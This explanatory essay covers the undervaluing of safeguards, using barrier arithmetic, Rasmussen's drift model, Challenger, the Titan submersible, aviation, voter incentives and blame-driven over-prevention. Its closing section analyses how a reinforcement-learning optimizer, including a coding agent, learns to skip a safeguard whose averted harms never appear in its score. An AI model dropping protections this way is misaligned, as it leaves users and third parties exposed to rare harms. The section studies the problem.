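A manager deciding whether to cut a safeguard needs to know what would happen if she removed it and kept the others. She needs to ask again after every removal, because the answer changes. If each of two safeguards is unnecessary while the other is in place, it doesn't follow that both can be removed. Two managers in different departments can easily make this mistake, each citing the other's safeguard as the reason for removing their own.

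### What a second barrier is worth

Consider a plant that has ten hazardous events a year, such as surges of pressure, and two independent barriers that each stop 99% of them. An event causes an accident only if it gets past both barriers, so the expected number of accidents a year is

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001.

With one barrier it is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

| Barriers | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents | Chance of five years without an accident |
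| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 99.5% |
| One | 0.1 | 10 years | 60.5% |
| None | 10 | About 5 weeks | Practically zero |

Removing one barrier makes accidents a hundred times more frequent, but the plant is still more likely than not to go more than six years without one, and by then the manager who removed the barrier may have changed jobs.

Together, the two barriers prevent 9.999 accidents a year, but removing either one alone would add only 0.099. The usual test credits each barrier only with the accidents that its own removal would cause, so the two together get credit for about 2% of the accidents they jointly prevent.

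Whether the second barrier is worth keeping depends on its cost and the cost of an accident. If an accident costs $10 million, the barrier saves an average of $990,000 a year, which justifies spending $200,000 a year on its upkeep. A manager who removes it still has a 60.5% chance of being able to report after five years that the plant has saved $1 million without an accident. If an accident costs only $1 million, the barrier saves an average of $99,000 a year, and keeping it is over-prevention. The plant's accident record would probably look the same in both cases.

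The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but real barriers often don't. The same technician may service both, or the same flood may disable both. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, the plant can expect an accident about once in 90 years instead of once in 1,000. Nobody could tell these rates apart from a few decades without accidents, since such a record is likely at either rate.

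### Rasmussen's model of drift

Protection can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If the plant's first barrier breaks and nobody notices, the second still stops 99% of hazardous events, and the plant will probably run for years without an accident. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen made this central to his explanation of large accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argues that breaching one of several overlapping defences has "no immediate, visible effect", so the defences are likely to decay whenever the pressure to save money dominates.

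Rasmussen pictured work as movement within a space with three boundaries, beyond which the business fails, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers try to avoid business failure by cutting costs, and workers try to avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary. People also try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas, and they have good reason to keep the ones that save money or effort. People at the firm notice its budget and workload every week, but they may learn where the safety boundary is only by crossing it.

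His main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 just after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several organisations. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies had overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company had allowed excess passengers. The company had also moved the ship to a port whose berth did not suit it, and was rushing its crews. Each decision saved somebody money or trouble, and none of the people involved could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used.

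Rasmussen concluded that if an extra precaution had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it later. That is hard to check, and it may be too pessimistic for this ferry. Captains had asked the company for a light on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were shut, and the company had refused. The light would have cost little and could have prevented this accident even if the drift had continued.

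A more general weakness in the evidence for the model is that Rasmussen relied on investigations of disasters, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find compromises, but these investigations don't show how many organisations made similar compromises without an accident, or resisted the pressure altogether. Researchers have since turned the model into a computer simulation, and *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that it reproduces the drift he described. This confirms that his assumptions lead to drift, but doesn't show how often they hold in real firms.

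Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, because people adapt and use them up. He thought safety campaigns work only as long as they continue to counteract the pressure of the work. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let workers practise near it. In the plant with two barriers, this could mean testing each barrier on a schedule and treating a failed test as seriously as an accident. Rasmussen added that working close to a known limit may be cheaper and safer than demanding a large margin that wears away unpredictably.

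### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup to the first. But cold stiffens rubber, and it was far colder that morning than at any earlier launch. Because cold could make both rings fail, they gave much less protection than two independent seals would have.

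Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters, which the design did not allow for. After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had at first suspected them of breaking rules to keep to the schedule. When a booster came back with a damaged ring, engineers analysed the damage, showed that the ring could have survived worse, and formally accepted the risk. The next time, similar damage counted as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

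The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to this reasoning. He argued that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion showed that something was wrong, and it made no sense to describe partial erosion as a safety margin. He compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next.

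The earlier flights contained useful evidence, but the people deciding whether to launch overlooked it. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove their case, partly because rings had also been damaged on a warm day. The discussion concentrated on flights with damage. When the commission later added the flights without any, the link between cold and damage became obvious. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, compared with only three of about twenty warmer ones.

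Vaughan's account is better at explaining how the official assessment shifted than at explaining what everyone believed. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster company, had warned his managers in writing six months before the Challenger accident that the seals could cause a loss of life.

### Near misses that people treat as successes

A flight that returns with a damaged seal is a near miss. In the plant with two barriers, a near miss occurs about once in ten years, when an event gets past the first barrier and the second stops it. Each one would have been an accident with a single barrier, so it is some of the best evidence that the second barrier matters. A manager may instead record it as another year without an accident.

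Experiments by Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, suggest that people do tend to read near misses this way. In the first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated the decisions of a manager whose space mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. Baron and Hershey found the same outcome bias in judgements of surgeons, but here the story also made it clear that luck had saved the mission.

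In the second set of studies, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm or take a safer option. Everyone received the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the risky option more often and felt that the risk was lower.

Some of this could be sensible learning. Suppose someone thinks the risk per storm is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. After three safe crossings she should favour the lower figure, and her overall estimate should fall from 20% to about 16%. But someone who already has good figures for the risk has little to learn from three lucky escapes. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded that participants felt safer although the statistical risk had not changed.

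The effect also depends on what people notice about the near miss. In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less cautious after near misses in which nothing bad happened, but more cautious after those that drew attention to how close someone had come to harm. How an organisation describes a near miss may therefore matter as much as whether anyone reports it.

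### The Titan submersible

The *Titan* was a small submarine that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. On 18 June 2023 its hull collapsed during a dive, killing all five people on board. The hull had survived 13 dives to the wreck in 2021 and 2022, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

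Thirteen safe dives are weak evidence that a submersible is safe. Even if every dive had carried the same risk, that record would have been compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as 21% per dive. The risk was probably not constant. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that the carbon-fibre cylinder likely failed progressively, as damage built up on each dive. When a structure wears out in this way, each successful dive leaves it a little weaker, so having been strong enough on one dive doesn't mean it will be strong enough on the next.

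OceanGate, the company that built and ran the submersible *Titan*, used its dives as evidence of safety. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that the company's published total included 49 dives by an earlier hull, which OceanGate had scrapped after finding a crack. The final hull made 11 test dives before it carried passengers towards the *Titanic*, none deeper than 170 metres. OceanGate had also tested it in a pressure chamber to the equivalent of 4,200 metres, but had never tested a hull of that construction until it broke, so it did not know how many dives the hull could survive.

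The company received one clear warning, on 15 July 2022. As the *Titan* was surfacing from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Sensors recorded a burst of noise and a sudden change in the strain on the hull. Investigators believe that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. The director of engineering reported the change in the readings to Stockton Rush, the chief executive. Rush decided that the submersible had moved in its frame and that no further investigation was necessary.

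Two more dives reached the *Titanic* safely within weeks, and a third went down to 2,954 metres. These dives were weak evidence that the bang was harmless. If the hull was now weaker, only two dives had tested it at full depth in that state, and two successes are compatible with a 78% risk of failure per dive. The strain data were much more informative. The NTSB plotted strain against depth, a standard method, and found that the hull's behaviour near the surface had changed after the 80th dive. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which hid the change.

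People at the time heard the bang and saw the strain readings shift, though the readings were easier for investigators to interpret once they knew the hull had failed. When a contractor passed on passengers' concerns about the noise, an OceanGate director told her that she lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company then sent her home.

The case only partly fits the idea that success bred confidence. The U.S. Coast Guard presents direct evidence that OceanGate used an inflated dive count to reassure its customers, but less direct evidence that Rush based his own confidence on the safe dives. It attributes his decision to continue mainly to lack of money, pressure to run the dives customers had paid for, and overconfidence in the design. Rush also trusted an acoustic system meant to warn the crew before the hull failed. Three of its eight sensors were probably not working, and nobody had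 established that it would give a warning in time.

OceanGate's own rules should have provided another safeguard. Staff were meant to log irregularities, convert them into "strikes" and cancel any dive with three. The Coast Guard found no dive that the company had cancelled under this rule. The *Titan* also had no outside inspection, whereas the nine other known crewed submersibles able to dive below 4,000 metres all operated under a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) or a military standard. Because the *Titan*'s safety depended so heavily on one man's judgement, one overruled engineer could have made little difference.

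### Why commercial aviation is different

Organisations can evidently resist the drift towards weaker protection in quiet years. The airline industry kept most of its safeguards and added others as flying became safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one for every 350,000 in 1968–1977, a nearly fortyfold fall in the risk of death per boarding.

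Part of the explanation is that an airline cannot quietly drop most of its safeguards. Outside regulators set the rules for design, maintenance and crew training, and independent investigators publish what they find after a crash. Airlines must inspect or replace many parts after a set number of flights, even if the parts seem fine, whereas OceanGate never worked out a limit of this kind for its hull.

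Aviation also has an unusual amount of evidence. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so a fault that occurs once in a million flights appears about 40 times a year. By comparison, the *Titan* made 13 dives to the wreck. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses in the United States. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and they have less reason to fear reporting to NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines. By counting these errors and near misses, the industry can notice a weakening safeguard before an accident happens.

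Habits within organisations may also help. Researchers call groups that run hazardous operations with very few accidents "high-reliability organisations". *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features they appear to share, including leaders who put safety first, independent channels for decisions, and authority for the people closest to a problem. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives the example of a circuit breaker tripping in the cockpit. A crew with these habits assumes that the aircraft has a real fault, even though it would be easier to assume that the breaker is acting up again. This research has the opposite bias from Rasmussen's because it starts from organisations with good records, and some organisations with the same habits may have had accidents.

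Aviation adopted these arrangements together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes suggest that outside scrutiny matters even when airliners have a long safety record. The American regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees, and a system that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. The regulator then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second crash less than five months after the first killed 157 people.

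Aviation has also removed safeguards on purpose, and done it safely. American rules once kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, so that a plane could land soon after losing an engine, and airlines flew three or four engines across oceans. As jet engines improved, regulators extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and later to 180. They based this on how often engines shut down in flight, without waiting for crashes to settle the matter. For 180 minutes, the target was about 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. At that rate, the chance that one engine fails during a seven-hour flight and the other fails during a three-hour diversion is roughly

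(2 × 7 × 0.00002) × (3 × 0.00002) ≈ 1 in 60 million.

As with the plant's two barriers, this holds only if the engines fail independently. The rules therefore discourage airlines from having the same mechanic work on both engines during one maintenance visit, because the mechanic could make the same mistake on both.

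## Who is rewarded for prevention: voters, managers and officials

Regulators could safely relax the rules for twin-engine airliners because they knew how often engines shut down in flight. Most people who decide on preventive measures have no comparable failure rate, and they answer to voters, employers or courts who know even less. A politician or manager who gets no credit for averted harm may prefer to spend the money on something people will notice, which leads to too little prevention. But it is equally hard to show that a measure averted nothing, so an official who fears blame can spend much more than the danger justifies without anyone being able to prove it.

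### How American voters respond to disaster spending

The best-known evidence that voters give politicians too little reason to prevent harm comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined county results from the five American presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They counted payments for lost crops and grants to affected households as relief, and flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while natural disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

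Counties differ in many ways that affect voting, so the study compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for the national swing at each election. It tested whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more of either kind of spending in the previous three years. It also adjusted for the damage the county had suffered. Counties that supported the president tended to get more relief, so it adjusted for the party's previous share of the vote as well.

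Voters rewarded relief. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points,

where 0.454 is the estimated effect and the study added $1 to each amount so that it could take logarithms of zero spending. That works out at about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

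Yet preparedness spending seems to have been very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more of it over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million, while the extra spending cost about $6.7 million. Each dollar avoided about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Including benefits in later years, discounted for interest and for wear on the defences, they estimated the total at about $15 per dollar spent.

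These figures are imprecise. The study's margin of error implies that each dollar spent avoided between about $1.60 and $13 of damage in one cycle. They are also averages, and if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next project would avoid less. But the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out the value of any lives saved. Even the bottom of the range suggests that the government was spending too little.

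It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness because its benefits are invisible. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no measurable reward for communal relief, such as clearing debris, although a cleared street is easy to see. Large preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice, earned no more votes than small ones, and projects that a president started and finished within one term earned no more than others. Perhaps voters mainly reward money they receive themselves. The data can't show whether they would reward a grant to strengthen their own roof as much, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

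Tentative evidence from one programme suggests that publicity may help politicians win votes for prevention. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to them in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

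### Voters who hear about prevention like it

Most American adults say they prefer disaster prevention to relief, although many political scientists concluded from these results that voters don't want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults in which 69% said the government should put disaster prevention before relief and 20% said the opposite. Even among people who distrusted the government, a majority chose prevention.

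Respondents also rated how likely they were to vote for imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, others had done so to spend more on relief, and the rest had done neither. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

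Both studies could be right, because everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done, whereas few voters in a real county know how much the president has spent on its flood defences. Like real voters, the people surveyed saw no averted harm, but they still rewarded the governor's effort. This suggests that politicians lose more votes because people don't hear about their preventive work than because people can't see the disasters it averts.

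The survey may make prevention look more popular than it is. It described prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which sounds as if the disaster is certain to come and the spending certain to stop it. It also measured support before any outcome was known. Respondents did not have to judge a governor later, when the preparedness paradox arises, for example after ten dry years have made a levee look unnecessary.

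Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general-election ballots since 1990. Voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of legislature-referred referendums on all subjects. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, and politicians may have held some of them in response to a recent disaster. But the results show that voters will often pay for prevention when asked directly.

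Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to a policy brief on that research, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think people care more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise her work on flood defences, so voters don't hear about it and she gets no credit, which seems to confirm her belief.

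### Why even rational voters might punish prevention

Publicity would do less good if voters distrusted the politicians who spend the money. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model of perfectly rational voters who don't know their politicians' motives. These voters are certain that politicians spend less on disaster prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

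A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 of every 100 mayors are honest and the other 20 want to build levees to enrich friends in the construction business. Half of all towns need a levee, but only the mayor has seen the engineers' report. If honest mayors build where a levee is needed and dishonest ones build everywhere, 40 honest mayors and 20 dishonest ones will build. One in three mayors who build is therefore dishonest, compared with one in five potential replacements. Voters who care most about honesty should then vote out every mayor who builds a levee.

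Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs will expect this and stop building levees, even in the 40 towns where they know one is needed. After that, only dishonest mayors build, so a new levee becomes even stronger evidence of dishonesty. Voters know that half the towns need a levee, but they can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Electing a different mayor wouldn't help, because the new one would have the same reason not to build.

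In this example, a needed levee and a useless one look the same to voters in a year without a flood. Publishing an independent engineer's report could solve this, because voters would no longer have to guess the mayor's motives from the levee alone.

The evidence for this kind of punishment is thin. Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate reasons for putting relief first, and the risk of corruption persuaded them less than several other reasons. The hypothetical governors who spent more on prevention also gained votes. But people have little reason to suspect a hypothetical governor's motives, which makes this a weak test of the model. Election data are not much better, because the model predicts that few politicians will risk spending that voters would punish, which would leave few cases to study.

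### Why measured work crowds out maintenance

Managers have a similar problem with their bosses. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the standard analysis, models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If effort on one task leaves less for another, tying pay strongly to the measured task will draw effort away from the unmeasured one.

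For example, suppose that a technician works 40 hours a week. Each hour she spends on production adds $50 of output, which the firm records. If she spends *m* hours on maintenance, she prevents breakdowns that would have cost an average of $400 × √*m* a week, which nobody records. The total value of her week is

50 × (40 − *m*) + 400 × √*m*,

which is highest at *m* = 16. Beyond that point, another hour of maintenance prevents less than $50 of damage.

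| Pay | Hours of production | Hours of maintenance | Recorded output | Averted breakdowns | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed wage | 24 | 16 | $1,200 | $1,600 | $2,800 |
| Bonus for output | 40 | 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

If her wage is fixed and she finds both tasks equally tiring, she has no reason to refuse a request to spend 16 hours on maintenance. Even a small bonus for output gives her a reason to drop maintenance altogether. Recorded output then rises by two thirds, while the value of her work falls by 29%. The firm will have more breakdowns, but they come irregularly and may look like bad luck. A bonus might also persuade her to work longer, but she would need to work 56 hours a week to match the value of her work on a fixed wage.

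This helps explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and know that workers would respond to a bonus. A fixed wage works better only if people still do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If the technician would do nothing without one, $2,000 of output is better than none. The firm could also give maintenance to another employee whose pay does not depend on output.

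Managers can neglect maintenance even without a bonus. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil. When managers missed a target, they could press people to work harder or improve the process. The gains from improving the process last longer but can take months or years to appear, so managers mostly pressed people to work harder. Once people had no more hours to give, they skipped maintenance and training.

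Skipping maintenance is tempting because equipment does not deteriorate at once, a delay that Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". Suppose a production line needs maintenance for 8 of its 40 hours a week. Skipping it raises output by 25% immediately. If the neglected line then loses 3% of its productivity each month, output stays above the old level for seven months, and a manager promoted within that time leaves with an excellent record. After a year, output is 13% below the old level.

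By then it is hard to go back, because setting aside eight hours a week for maintenance again would at first cut output to 31% below the old level, when the manager is already missing her targets. She is more likely to demand more production, which wears out the line faster. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. A manager at an electronics plant told them that supervisors spent all their time keeping the line running and had none left for preventive maintenance, calling it "a kind of snowball effect that just kept getting worse."

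Most of the organisations they studied had fallen into the trap. Managers in the few that avoided it often reserved the time saved by early improvements for further improvement. The theory came from two projects at one carmaker, and the case studies were not a random sample of firms, so they are better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is. According to MIT Sloan, Repenning was still discussing the problem in connection with a 2025 book, particularly as it affects high-risk industries where feedback comes slowly.

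### When fear of blame leads to too much prevention

Quiggin thinks that before 2000, incentives favoured managers who recommended prevention. If a manager proposed fixing computers only when they failed and was right, the organisation saved money but she gained little. If a system then broke down, people would blame her, even if the date change to 2000 had nothing to do with it. A manager who recommended repairing everything was much safer, because if nothing went wrong she could say that the repairs had worked.

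Suppose a $1 million repair would remove a 1% chance of a failure costing $20 million. The repair reduces the expected loss by only $200,000, so it is clearly over-prevention. But the firm pays for the repair, and a manager who refuses it runs a 1% chance of being blamed for ignoring the warning. She has good reason to approve it even if she knows these figures.

Lawsuits strengthened this incentive. Quiggin argues that American juries have little sympathy for organisations that knowingly ignore a small risk. The Year 2000 fault was easy for jurors to understand, and firms could repair it completely, at great expense, except in the chips inside machines. A firm that had not made the repair and then suffered a failure would almost certainly have lost in court, while nobody sued the firms that had spent too much.

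He also points out that the panic was mostly confined to English-speaking countries, where people rely more on such lawsuits. That fits his explanation, but those countries also share news and ideas, as he acknowledges, so their alarm may simply have spread from one to another. He uses managers' incentives to infer what they feared, and offers no direct evidence of why particular managers approved repairs.

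Quiggin concludes more generally that organisations hear less doubt than they need, because sceptics share the savings with everyone when they are right but take most of the blame themselves when they are wrong. He suggests evaluating preventive programmes afterwards and giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when it considered making someone a saint. He doubts that either reform would have prevented the overspending on computer repairs, but thinks they might have reduced it.

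The best-known example of the same incentive, he says, is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a $1,000 scan found a dangerous, treatable condition in one of every 50,000 patients with an ordinary headache, finding each case would cost $50 million, and that money would probably save more lives elsewhere. But the doctor doesn't pay for the scan. If she skips it, the one patient in 50,000 can sue her, while the people who would have benefited from spending the money elsewhere will never know who they are.

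Defensive medicine can mean less care as well as more. A doctor can protect herself by turning away patients whose treatment is likely to go badly, and these may be the people who need her most. Some tests that doctors order out of fear are also worth doing for the patient's sake.

Politicians seem to have less to fear from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party lost few votes, if any, because of disaster damage, although the effect may be larger when damage occurs close to an election. One exception is an American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election, described in a 2006 study by Arceneaux and Stein that Gilens and colleagues cite. Most residents had an opinion on whether the government had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those opinions were linked to opposition to the mayor.

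Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005, may be another exception. The government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered news reports of the mishandled early response, though many other issues affected those elections.

### Counterterrorism that voters can see

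After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American politicians knew that voters might blame the government for another attack. *A Policy Maker's Dilemma*, a study described in Boing Boing's *Probability neglect* (2011), argues that officials' decisions may depend on both the likelihood of an attack and the blame they expect if one occurs.

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government's choices when voters can see only some of its counterterrorism work. The government can fund visible measures that stop one type of attack, such as airport screening, or general measures that voters can't see, such as intelligence work. When politicians and voters want different things, voters have to judge the government by what they can observe, so the government favours visible measures. A terrorist group can respond by choosing a different type of attack.

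Suppose attacks on planes, trains and stadiums each succeed half the time. For the same money, the government can either screen air passengers, which cuts the success rate of attacks on planes to 10%, or improve its intelligence gathering, which cuts the rate for all three targets to 30%. If the terrorists are equally happy to attack any target, screening only moves them to trains and stadiums, where they still succeed half the time. Intelligence gathering is therefore the better choice. But passengers see the scanners every time they fly, and a year without an attack on a plane looks like proof that the scanners worked.

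Screening looks better if terrorists particularly want to attack planes, or if such attacks would kill many more people. The example also assumes that terrorists know which targets are protected. Even so, a government could spend too much on counterterrorism overall but too little on the part that does the most good.

Healy and Malhotra treat airport security as an exception that is consistent with their findings on disasters. They think governments may have spent too much on it because voters can see it, but spend too little on flood defences that few people notice.

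### When to expect too little and when too much

The same decision-maker could buy a wasteful measure and refuse a valuable one. The table below compares the computer repair from the earlier example with a levee. In both cases, blame for a disaster would cost the decision-maker $500,000 in future earnings, and the trouble and lost goodwill from asking for the money are equivalent to losing $1,000.

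| | Computer repair | Levee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in the chance of harm | 1% | 10% |
| Loss if the harm occurs | $20 million | $100 million |
| Reduction in expected loss | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of the measure | $1 million | $4 million |
| Chance that people blame her if the harm occurs | 100% | 1% |
| Expected blame she avoids by acting | $5,000 | $500 |
| Personal cost of acting | $1,000 | $1,000 |
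| What she does | Approves it, wasting money | Refuses it, leaving the town at risk |

She makes the wrong choice both times because her personal stake depends mostly on whether people would blame her, and little on the size of the danger. A manager who ignores a warning about her own computers has nobody else to blame, whereas a mayor can blame the weather or her predecessors, and may have left office before the flood comes.

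Blame is also more likely when the danger is already well known, because it is hard to claim that nobody could have known about a danger that has been in the news for two years. This makes over-prevention more likely too. Both are less likely when the danger is little known, even if specialists have written about it for decades.

Visible effort earns officials credit, which makes prevention more likely whether or not it is worthwhile. If a public opening ceremony for the levee were worth $600 to the mayor's career, her total gain would be $1,100 and she would build it. Here the credit improves her decision, but the same $600 could also lead her to build a levee that the town doesn't need.

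Too little prevention is therefore most likely when the danger is little known, the work is hidden and nobody in particular would be blamed, as is often the case with routine maintenance. Too much is most likely when the danger is well known, people can see the effort and one person would clearly be responsible for a failure, as with airport security or the Year 2000 repairs. These conditions fit the cases partly because they were drawn from them, and many more preventive programmes would have to be compared to find out how well they predict spending elsewhere.

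Voters' priorities can also change while the danger stays the same. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees, planning to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still incomplete when Katrina struck. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra see this apparent change as a sign that even a disaster like Katrina is likely to draw only temporary attention to preparedness. However, the second survey asked for one concern instead of two, and repairs since the storm may have reassured some people.

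## Why an optimizer scored on observed outcomes gives up protection

Voters and managers who neglect protection can at least imagine the harm, and some remember it, but a machine-learning system that learns only from its score can do neither. Such a system is an optimizer, meaning a person, organisation or machine-learning system that changes its behaviour to raise a score. Its score is usually an observed-outcome score, which counts only what happened, not what was averted.

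In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times. A program scores each attempt, called an episode, and training makes actions followed by higher scores more likely. Developers train coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software) partly this way, rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. The method is powerful because it works without an explanation of why an action was good, but for the same reason, an action whose only benefit is averting a harm may earn no reward.

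### A safeguard worth ten times its cost

Suppose that a safeguard costs 0.01 points per episode. Without it, a loss of 10,000 points strikes once in 100,000 episodes on average. The expected loss without the safeguard is therefore

10,000 / 100,000 = 0.1 points per episode,

so the safeguard is worth ten times what it costs.

Now suppose that during training the system goes without the safeguard for 10,000 episodes. The chance that no loss occurs in that time is

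(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%.

If the harm that the safeguard prevents never occurs during training, every episode without the safeguard scores 0.01 points higher than it would have with it, so training makes the system less and less likely to use it. But if people then use the system for a million episodes, it will gain 10,000 points by skipping the safeguard and lose about 100,000 to harm that the safeguard would have prevented.

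The training record is far too short to justify dropping the safeguard. By the rule of three, 10,000 episodes without a loss are still compatible with a loss rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the optimizer would lose an average of 3 points per episode without the safeguard, 300 times what the safeguard deducts. Simple reward-based training does not account for this uncertainty, and in effect treats the loss rate as zero.

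Longer training changes the result.

| Episodes without the safeguard | Expected number of losses | Chance of no loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

In a million episodes, the number of losses will usually be between 4 and 16. The estimated loss from going without the safeguard is then between 0.04 and 0.16 points per episode, well above 0.01, so the system learns to keep the safeguard.

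This remedy has limits. Running a million unprotected episodes for real would lose about 100,000 points, so developers would want to simulate them, but a simulation includes a rare failure only if somebody thought to put it there. Training must also give old episodes as much weight as new ones. If it uses only the latest 10,000, those will contain no loss about 90% of the time, however long training lasts.

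The example also makes the safeguard's effect on the score unrealistically easy to detect. Suppose that scores vary by about 1 point between episodes for unrelated reasons. After 10,000 episodes with the safeguard and 10,000 without, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 0.014 points, which is more than the safeguard lowers the score. Even if no loss occurred, the safeguard would then look wasteful in about three training runs out of four, instead of in all of them. Some safeguards that lower the score only slightly may survive because random variation hides the reduction.

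The one run in ten that includes a loss produces the opposite error. A single loss in 10,000 episodes makes an unprotected system appear to lose 1 point per episode, ten times the true figure. A system trained on that record would accept a safeguard that lowers its score by 0.5 points per episode, which is over-prevention. The estimates are correct when averaged across runs, although nearly every individual run gives a wrong one.

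### Four ways a score can miss an averted harm

A score based on observed outcomes can undervalue a safeguard because the harm it prevents is rare. It can also do so for other reasons, but rarity is the only one that more episodes of the same kind will fix.

| Reason | Example | Would more of the same data help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm is too rare to appear in training | A loss that strikes once in 100,000 episodes | Yes |
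| The harm comes after scoring ends | Fast charging that wears out a van's battery years later | No |
| The harm falls on something the score omits | A warehouse robot that injures workers but is scored on parcels moved | No |
| The training data come from a protected world | Records of patients whom doctors had already treated | No, the error only looks more certain |

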